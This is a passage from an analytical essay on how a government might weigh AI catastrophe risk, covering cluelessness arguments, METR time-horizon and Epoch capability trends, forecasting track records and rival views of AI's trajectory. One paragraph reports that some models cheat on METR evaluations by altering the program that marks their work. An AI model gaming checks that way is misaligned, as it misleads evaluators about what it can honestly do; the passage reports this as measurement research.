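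Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments for prioritising AI with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if his existence is very unlikely, because belief might bring infinite happiness. Similarly, giving extinction an almost unlimited negative value, because of all the people who would never be born, leads to the fanaticism that Kinney was willing to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can also lead to drastic conclusions. A 1% chance that all eight billion people die means 80 million expected deaths, which would seem to justify stopping AI development.

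The comparison with Pascal's wager doesn't fit every case for prioritising AI. A 1% risk is not tiny, and a household can insure against a much smaller risk of fire without being fanatical. If good evidence supported the disputed estimates, they would justify some spending without any appeal to future generations. The real objection to a 1% figure is the lack of evidence for it, which is a separate problem from Pascal's wager.

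Pascal's problem is much more serious when the argument relies on the far future. Mogensen reports a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies about 10^16 future lives. With that many lives at stake, cutting the risk by one in ten trillion would be worth as much as a flood wall that was certain to save 1,000 people. But nobody could tell whether a policy had raised or lowered the risk by such a small amount, and any policy might do either, including building the flood wall. A policy's unmeasurable effects on extinction risk may therefore outweigh all its measurable benefits.

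### Cluelessness

This is the problem of *cluelessness*, which one of Kinney's readers raised about saving a drowning child. It also affects much smaller decisions. A man who stops to help an old woman across the road delays her, himself and other travellers by a few seconds. That can change which child some couple conceives that evening, and therefore everything the child and its descendants do. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves rejects both the idea that such effects fade like ripples on a pond and the idea that they cancel out in practice. If someone takes 10,000 steps, each forwards or backwards at random, they will on average finish about 80 steps from where they began, and the distance tends to grow with the number of steps.

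Greaves nevertheless thinks that these cases are harmless. Helping the woman might lead to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and we have no reason to think one more likely than the other. If the two possibilities should get equal probabilities, they don't affect which action has the higher expected value. She calls this *simple* cluelessness.

*Complex* cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. There is good evidence that the nets save children's lives, but saving children also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Outside funding may also weaken pressure on governments to provide health care. These effects could be larger than the direct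 benefit, and unlike the stories about the dictator, they don't come in matching pairs. The discussion note *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

Mogensen draws a more radical conclusion. He compares a bednet charity, which saves a young child's life for roughly $4,500, with one that spends about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a special experience, such as a day as Batman's sidekick. He argues that the long-term effects of saving lives are so uncertain that some reasonable probabilities favour the second charity. Under the maximality rule, someone who cares only about the total good would then have no obligation to choose the bednets. Mogensen admits that he can't prove that reasonable probabilities vary this widely, and he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities. But he can't find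 a theory that supports those rankings while giving due weight to the far future and the depth of our uncertainty.

Better methods of controlling AI systems might prevent a disaster, but they might also encourage companies to release more dangerous systems sooner. A government can't assume that these effects cancel out just because it is unsure which is larger.

### Consequences that nobody has thought of

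Anthony DiGiovanni goes further in a series of posts on *unawareness*, the condition of not having thought of some possible consequences at all, or of having only a vague idea of them. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposes a version of expected value that allows for it. He restates the case for suspending judgement in a later summary, *Cluelessness* (2026), roughly as follows:

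1. To prefer one action to another for the sake of everyone, everywhere and at all times, people need a reason to expect that its total consequences are better.
2. If they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason, and a "best guess" does not supply one.
3. People do understand the total consequences of their actions that coarsely.

So concern for the total good never justifies preferring one action to another. This directly challenges the claim that a coarse forecast can guide action. Suppose a policy's foreseen effects are worth 10 and its unforeseen effects could be worth anything from −50 to 50. The total is then between −40 and 60, so the government can't say whether the policy is better than doing nothing.

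DiGiovanni argues that the unknown effects should not count as zero merely because nobody knows whether they are positive or negative, since not knowing the direction is different from knowing that the two directions balance exactly. He adds that discovering a new consequence should change what people expect of the consequences still undiscovered, which upsets the balance. He is right that zero is an assumption, but so are −50 and 50, and his conclusion depends on the range being wide enough to cross zero.

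Other critics say that people have to choose something, so they may as well follow their best guess. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't show that either option is better overall. This is correct, but it is little help to a minister who has to sign a budget. A better version of the objection is that people's intuitions are at least slightly more reliable than chance, which would be enough to favour one option. DiGiovanni responds that nobody has direct evidence of this for total consequences, and that research on near-term forecasting is only weak evidence.

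DiGiovanni credits Ngo with the objection that the argument proves too much, since people are also unaware of many consequences in ordinary life and aren't clueless there. DiGiovanni answers that intuitions deserve trust when people understand the mechanisms involved and have often succeeded in similar cases. He contrasts this with attempts to improve the whole future, where people have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. This standard is reasonable, but it doesn't draw a sharp boundary in the wide range of cases between preventing floods over the next 30 years, which meets it, and improving the universe, which doesn't.

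DiGiovanni says that the argument applies only to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values, and that more local values can still guide people. So even if DiGiovanni is right, a government that wants to protect its citizens over the next few decades can compare flood walls with vaccines without adding up consequences across the universe. The argument is a serious problem for anyone who would base AI's priority on trillions of future lives, whether they would put it first or last.

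The government can't dismiss the problem entirely, though. AI safety measures partly fail DiGiovanni's standard even over 20 years, because nobody has a record of preventing AI catastrophes or understands the mechanisms well. The government therefore has reason to prefer measures whose benefits don't depend on a long chain of unfamiliar effects. A secure backup for the power grid, for example, would help in a storm as well as in an attack by an AI system.

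Another response DiGiovanni mentions is to set aside the consequences people are clueless about and judge actions by the rest. He thinks people who do this should arguably prioritise near-term problems. Many critics of AI risk reach the same conclusion for different reasons.

### Does AI catastrophe distract from present harms?

These critics say that talk of extinction diverts attention and money from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and invasions of privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch both made this complaint in 2023, and *Nature* published an editorial to similar effect. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from such sources. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

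- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps AI companies turn public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about AI systems that don't exist yet.

If it does these things, the argument continues, it distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt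 with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that online searches about AI ethics, and funding for organisations working on it, had held steady or grown as concern about existential risk increased.

This evidence counts against the claim that present harms have dropped off the agenda. It is weaker against the claim that present harms would otherwise have received more attention, because all kinds of interest in AI were growing at the time. If funding for work on bias rose by 10% but would otherwise have risen by 30%, there was still a distraction. The examples from politics are also few and mostly American, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development. They are therefore not neutral in the dispute,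 though that is no reason to reject their analysis.

Swoboda and colleagues' best point is that attention isn't always zero-sum. A law that makes companies report serious AI accidents could help victims of today's systems and give early warning of worse failures. They accept that some trade-offs remain. For instance, removing biased and toxic text from training data may greatly help people whom AI systems treat unfairly without doing anything to prevent a loss of control.

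Money from a fixed budget is zero-sum, whether or not attention is. If the government moves £10 million from helping victims of AI-assisted fraud to research on loss of control, the victims lose that help. The critics are right to ask what the victims would get in return. The break-even rule applies to present harms as well. A harm that is already happening has a probability of 100%, so a measure against it is worth L × r, with no discount for uncertainty. If fraud causes a loss of 5 and the money would prevent a fifth of it, the gain is 1, which is twice the most that the same money could achieve against threat A in the earlier example. If the money would prevent only a twentieth of the loss, the gain is 0.25, and the money might achieve more against threat A.

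## Measured AI trends

A government that wants to apply the break-even rule to advanced AI has no record of past AI catastrophes, but it has several records of how fast AI systems are improving. It can't get the probability of a catastrophe from these trends, though they may help it estimate how soon AI systems will reach a given level of ability.

### Training compute

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, splits the roughly fourfold yearly growth in training compute into two parts. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation and developers spend about 2.5 times as much, which together gives a factor of 3.75. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to reach the same performance by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying all three factors gives 11.25, so "effective compute" grows roughly tenfold a year.

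Hardware has improved at about the same rate for six decades, but spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for much longer. At that rate, $1 billion would grow to about $9.5 trillion in ten years, nearly a third of what the American economy now produces in a year. If spending levelled off, a hundredfold increase in training compute would take about 11 years instead of three and a half. The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. Some estimates put it at sixfold a year instead of threefold, a difference that changes effective compute by a factor of 32 over five years.

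### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Compute is an input, so forecasters also need a measure of what the resulting models can do. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models all score near zero and later ones near 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model. This makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks, if enough other models were tested on both.

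OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 on this index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The latest rise was about 16 points a year. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a score of 150 is not 20% better than one of 125. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to a doubling in the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. At 16 points a year, that length would double roughly every four months.

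Epoch AI also looked for a recent speed-up and found one on three measures, all focused on programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models can't use outside tools. Developers have not focused on that kind of problem in training, which may explain the difference, but Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data to compare against.

### How METR measures a time horizon

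METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do without human help. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
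2. Each AI model attempts each task six times, and METR scores the attempts automatically.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β measures how sharply success falls with length. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, for example, the model succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks but only 20% of 64-hour ones.

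A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies from one task to another. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The next table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The first four rows predate a March 2026 correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

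| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

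### Forecasting a level and forecasting a date

METR's doubling times depend on where the trend starts. In its January revision, METR (2026) estimated 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. The last figure is in line with the seven months that Ziegler and colleagues reported. A later fit to 26 models, which Poleg reports, gives 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over the whole period, so the choice of starting year matters more than the latest data.

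If d is the doubling time in days, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(730/d) over two years. Growing a hundredfold takes 6.64 doublings, or 6.64 × d days.

| Doubling time | Growth over two years | Time until horizons are 100 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 295 times | 1.6 years |
| 131 days | 48 times | 2.4 years |
| 196 days | 13 times | 3.6 years |

If horizons start at 16 hours, the forecast for two years later ranges from about five weeks of full-time work to more than two years of it. The forecast date for reaching 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks of full-time work, varies less, from 1.6 to 3.6 years away. An error in the growth rate compounds when we forecast a level, because the rate is in the exponent. The highest and lowest levels differ by a factor of about 22 after two years and about 500 after four. When we forecast a date, we multiply the doubling time by a fixed number, so the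 latest date is always 2.2 times as far away as the earliest.

Errors in the starting point also affect a forecast date less. The top of Mythos Preview's interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or only 2.7 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the forecast dates from the two ends of the interval differ by about a year.

A range of dates is a coarse forecast, but it can inform a decision such as when an agency for testing AI models must be ready. It is only as good as the assumption that the trend continues. If horizons doubled every 131 days for a year and the doubling time then halved, they would become 100 times longer after 1.7 years, instead of the 2.4 years it would take if the trend held. If the doubling time instead doubled after a year, this would take 3.8 years. If growth stopped after a year, horizons would stay at about seven times today's level and never become 100 times longer. A steady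 trend is therefore a better guide to how early a government should be ready than to the latest date by which something must happen.

We can't tell from the data when growth will stop. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR has not fitted a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and tiny differences in the data would produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. We would therefore expect a good exponential fit whether the trend had ten years left or ten months.

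Growth could also speed up, especially if AI systems automate more AI research. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that earlier growth may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't assess the finding properly.

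### How good are the measurements?

METR has very few tasks that are hard enough for the best models. Its January revision covered 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had human timings for only five of those and estimated the length of the rest. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) adds that no task was longer than 30 hours and that the limited choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. To fit the curve well, METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks, so the upper limit of its horizon was hard to establish. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

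Adding long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, not counting failed attempts or the time needed to write the tasks.

Estimates of past progress also depend on the tasks used. When METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early estimates and a higher later one made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Although METR thinks the new tasks are better, the models' capabilities had not changed.

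Another difficulty is that some models cheat, getting a high score without doing the task, for example by altering the program that marks their work. In June 2026 METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring the cheating. For example, a model that succeeds honestly in four runs out of ten, fails in three and cheats in three would have a success rate of 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the examiner discards those runs. People who want to know whether a model can do honest work might prefer the first number, but the cheating itself may be more important to someone who is worried about losing control of AI systems.

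Even if task times were measured perfectly, multiplying them by the same factor wouldn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes but climbs fairly steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the growth in their time horizons in that period came from the uneven relationship between task time and difficulty. A forecaster who starts the trend in 2023 includes that stretch and may overestimate later growth.

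*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, describes capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one new task, models designed tests of AI ability for METR to use, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

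### Benchmarks and real work

Most benchmarks consist of problems that a computer can mark, because these are inexpensive to score thousands of times. Developers also use such problems to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Models may therefore improve fastest at the kind of work that benchmarks measure.

METR doesn't claim that its tasks represent ordinary jobs. They come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a company's history or code. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real ones, which includes that they involve no other people or AI agents to work with or compete against, and that few are tasks where a mistake has serious consequences. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. This goes too far, since a model that can't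 fix a self-contained program is unlikely to manage a messier one. But he is right that a model that can fix the self-contained program may still fail on the messier one.

The human timings also make tasks look longer than they are for an insider. METR likens the people it hires to new employees, and Naam reports estimates that a specialist who knows the project could be up to ten times as fast. If the gap is always tenfold, the forecast growth rate is unaffected, but the forecast dates become later by 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at 131 days per doubling. If the gap widens as tasks get longer, the growth rate is wrong too.

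AI companies have begun to publish evidence from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

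Naam uses such data to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from the capabilities index are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the charts imply.

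A rough calculation from OpenAI's figures suggests that agents have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but remain unreliable on short ones. If we treat the two groups of tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and fit METR's kind of curve to the results, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes in March to two and a quarter hours in October, doubling every five months. This is close to the benchmark trend. But the 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16, whereas on METR's own tasks the two horizons have grown at similar rates. The calculation is rough because it uses two points for each month and the 80% figures lie far below the shortest tasks in the data.

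The relevant horizon depends on the use. A company that wants to replace an accountant with AI needs reliability, but a criminal who can try the same attack on a thousand targets may need only a low success rate.

Newer models still solve hard problems better than they understand what someone wants. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has very high intelligence but very low wisdom. He says it can solve extremely hard problems and still struggle to work out the user's intentions. This is one reviewer's impression of a new product, though it fits METR's results on judgement.

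### How well have technology forecasts done?

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested simple extrapolation on historical data for 66 technologies, including solar panels and computer chips. They picked many past dates, estimated each technology's rate of improvement from the years before each date, and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened next.

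In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock. Let K be the typical size of a shock, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the rate, and τ the number of years ahead. The typical forecast error is then

K × √(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out. The second comes from estimating the rate from a limited record, and the effect of an error in the rate grows every year. With five past changes, the typical forecast error is about 1.1K one year ahead, 3.2K five years ahead and 5.5K ten years ahead. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with a correction that makes the five- and ten-year errors about 30% larger, and their corrected formula described the actual errors well.

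We can apply the simple version to time horizons with an invented K. Suppose horizons grow by 2.8 doublings a year on average, with a typical shock of one doubling, and we have three years of data. The typical error two years ahead is 1.8 doublings, a factor of about 3.6 in either direction. Five years ahead, it is 3.7 doublings, a factor of about 13. The forecast would still be informative, since the expected growth over five years is 14 doublings, but it would be a poor basis for a precise plan.

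Farmer and Lafond's test counters the claim that technological progress is always too complex to extrapolate. But it is better evidence about the price of computation than about the abilities of AI models, because they mostly studied costs, which economists can measure in much the same way for decades. Technologies that failed early are also less likely to have records long enough to test.

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have often been too low. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest with prizes for forecasting the best scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition maths problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best score was 50.3%, which they had not expected until about 2025. Progress was slower than they expected on another benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers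 could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern when it checked the near-term questions from its 2022 tournament. On three AI benchmarks and a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters put the chance of a gold-medal performance at the olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced one in July 2025. The experts did better on these questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the subjects in the tournament. Accuracy on the near-term questions was also not correlated with estimates of existential risk, so the results don't show whose extinction estimates are more reliable.

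The institute's more recent forecasts concern a much more demanding milestone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of its members would agree that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. According to another of the institute's 2026 reports, recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

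Forecasts of fast AI progress have also been wrong. Naam writes that the original "AI 2027", a well-known scenario, overestimated by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks that models could complete. "AI 2027" had warned that benchmark times and real times might differ greatly, and its forecasts have since been revised. These errors don't cancel out the errors on MATH, because people underestimated how quickly models would learn to solve well-defined problems, while at least one influential group overestimated how quickly this would carry over into ordinary research.

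### Which signals deserve trust?

Sarma and colleagues grade the signals that forecasters use. They rate compute highly because it follows from the economics of hardware. They also see predictive value in capital investment, since investors have their own money at stake, and in scaling laws, which relate a model's performance in training to its size, data and compute. Benchmarks are less dependable, since leading ones often stop distinguishing between models within two years and their answers can leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues give a low rating to specific dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, because rewording the question can move experts' answers by ten to fifteen years.

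Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it, so its claims need checking against their sources. The report's high grade for compute agrees with the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues collected. The report is also right that the median date by which researchers expect machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. It calls the later survey the most recent large one as of early 2026, but that survey dates from 2023. Sarma and colleagues also treat the move towards earlier dates as stronger evidence because several independent methods show it. The methods aren't very independent, since survey respondents and prediction-market traders can use the same compute projections and benchmark results.

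Investment is also a limited signal, because spending on AI is better evidence of how many data centres companies will build than of what the models inside them will be able to do. Investors similarly put large sums into railways in the 1840s and internet companies in the 1990s, which was good evidence that someone would lay the track or the cable but poor evidence of what the investment would earn. The most predictable signals therefore bear only indirectly on whether more capable systems would cause a catastrophe, which is the question that matters most to the government.

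## Unmeasured pathways from capability to catastrophe

We can split the probability of an AI catastrophe by, say, 2040 into two factors: the probability that AI systems reach some dangerous level of capability by then, and the probability of a catastrophe if they do. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that forecasters rely on measured trends to put the first factor between 50% and 90%. They have no measured trend for the second, and their estimates of it range from 0.1% to 10%. The probability of catastrophe would then be between 0.05%, from multiplying the two lowest estimates, and 9%, from multiplying the two highest.

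The top of that range is 180 times the bottom. Capability contributes a ratio of 1.8, and the step from capability to catastrophe contributes a ratio of 100. If a perfect forecast put the first factor at 0.7, the product would still run from 0.0007 to 0.07. If researchers instead narrowed only the second factor, to between 0.005 and 0.02, the product would run from 0.0025 to 0.018, a ratio of about seven.

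Suppose the government is considering a measure that breaks even at a probability of 1%. The measure is worth adopting at every capability forecast in the range if the second factor is above 2%, and at none of them if it is below about 1.1%. Two advisers who put the second factor at 0.5% and 5% will therefore disagree about the measure even if they agree on every trend.

A capability trend leaves at least five questions open. Will progress continue by the same methods? How fast will AI systems spread through the economy and government? Will they speed up AI research? Will they pursue goals that nobody intended? Will institutions stop harm in time? Only the first belongs mainly to the capability factor.

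### Three disputes about the course of AI

Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement among forecasters to three disputes, which they call capability, diffusion and takeoff.

The *capability* dispute is about whether developers can reach human-level AI by giving today's methods more compute and data. Optimists point out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude. Sceptics reply that models still fail on unfamiliar problems and that, between 2026 and 2032, developers may run out of good public text written by people. Some sceptics also doubt that current systems could invent the methods needed to replace them.

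Some of the sudden jumps in AI models' abilities disappear when researchers use a finer measure than right or wrong. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, it solves about 0.1% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. The ability seems to appear suddenly if researchers record only the final answers, even when the model is improving steadily at each step. Recording the steps helps forecast capability, provided researchers know in advance which steps to record.

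Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect the resulting models to score higher on benchmarks, so the test is whether they also handle new kinds of problems.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through the economy and society. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but electricity took decades to make factories much more productive. Studies of AI at work have found mixed results. Consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but worse work on tasks outside them. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now well out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people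 how much AI helps them.

This dispute may be hard to settle by waiting, because we would expect slow economic effects both if the barriers to using AI are permanent and if AI is as important as electricity but still in its early years.

Today's AI capabilities will probably spread as costs fall, even if they stop improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A pathway that begins with criminals using AI may therefore depend more on lower costs than on more capable systems.

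*Takeoff* is the period after AI reaches human level, and researchers disagree about how quickly capabilities would then grow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff "slow" if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would therefore include a doubling in four years, which means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

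People who expect a gradual takeoff think each improvement will reach the public and have visible effects before the next big one. Others think AI systems could automate AI research inside a company and compress years of progress into months, while outsiders see little of it. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold back progress for a decade or more after AI automates research.

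All three disputes are mainly about speed. A forecaster who settled them would know roughly when very capable systems will arrive, how widely people will use them and how much warning there will be, but not what those systems will try to do or whether anyone could stop them. The forecaster could consistently expect a rapid takeoff to produce obedient systems or a slow one to end in disaster.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

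In April 2025 two groups published very different accounts of where the trends lead. *AI 2027* described AI systems automating AI research and soon becoming far more capable than people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI will change society about as much and as gradually as electricity did.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from a new AI method to its effects into four stages. Researchers invent the method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms adopt the products, and society slowly reorganises around them. They think each stage has its own speed limit. AlphaZero, an AI system, could teach itself chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but developing them took more than two decades because a mistake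 on the road can kill someone.

A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how a good test score can mislead. It appeared accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" team reply that hospitals are a poor guide to how quickly AI will be adopted. They expect the boldest users to set the pace, and think the ones who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. They cite a survey in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital having chosen to adopt it. They also question the proposed limits on how fast AI can learn. Teenagers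 learn to drive in a few months, they argue, so the two decades spent developing self-driving cars can't be a fixed minimum, and future AI systems may need much less practice than today's.

Each side has a good point about a different pathway. The caution of hospitals, banks and power companies hardly matters if AI companies can automate their own research, but it matters a great deal if a catastrophe requires AI systems to control things that people depend on. The driving example shows that fast learning is possible, but not that AI developers are close to achieving it.

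The two groups later found that they agreed about most of the near future. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from 2025, they accept the following:

- AI systems could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- Even at the end of 2029, AI systems might still fail at simple jobs such as booking a flight.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
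- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend.
- A rapid and secret growth in AI capabilities would be dangerous.

They also agree that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people. Three of the "AI 2027" authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, and they expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think laboratory work alone can't produce such systems, because they would have to learn from the real world, at the pace events unfold there. Both expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

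So both groups can look at the same rise in AI capabilities and see no reason to change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less confident in their view, since it concerns what happens after capabilities improve. Their position is consistent, but it means capability trends can't test it. Evidence that AI had automated its own improvement would come closer to a test, and in the joint statement they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if this happens.

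A few of their predictions are easier to check. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems beat debate champions at persuasion and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, so these results don't contradict the prediction as worded, but it looks much less safe than it did. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, repeats several of the AI Futures Project's points with another year of evidence.

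One forecaster's record suggests that social effects are harder to predict than capabilities. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", published a year-by-year forecast, "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but they say that his predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction, and that he has conceded this. This is a single case chosen by people who disagree with him, but it fits the two-factor example, in which the effects are much less certain than the technology.

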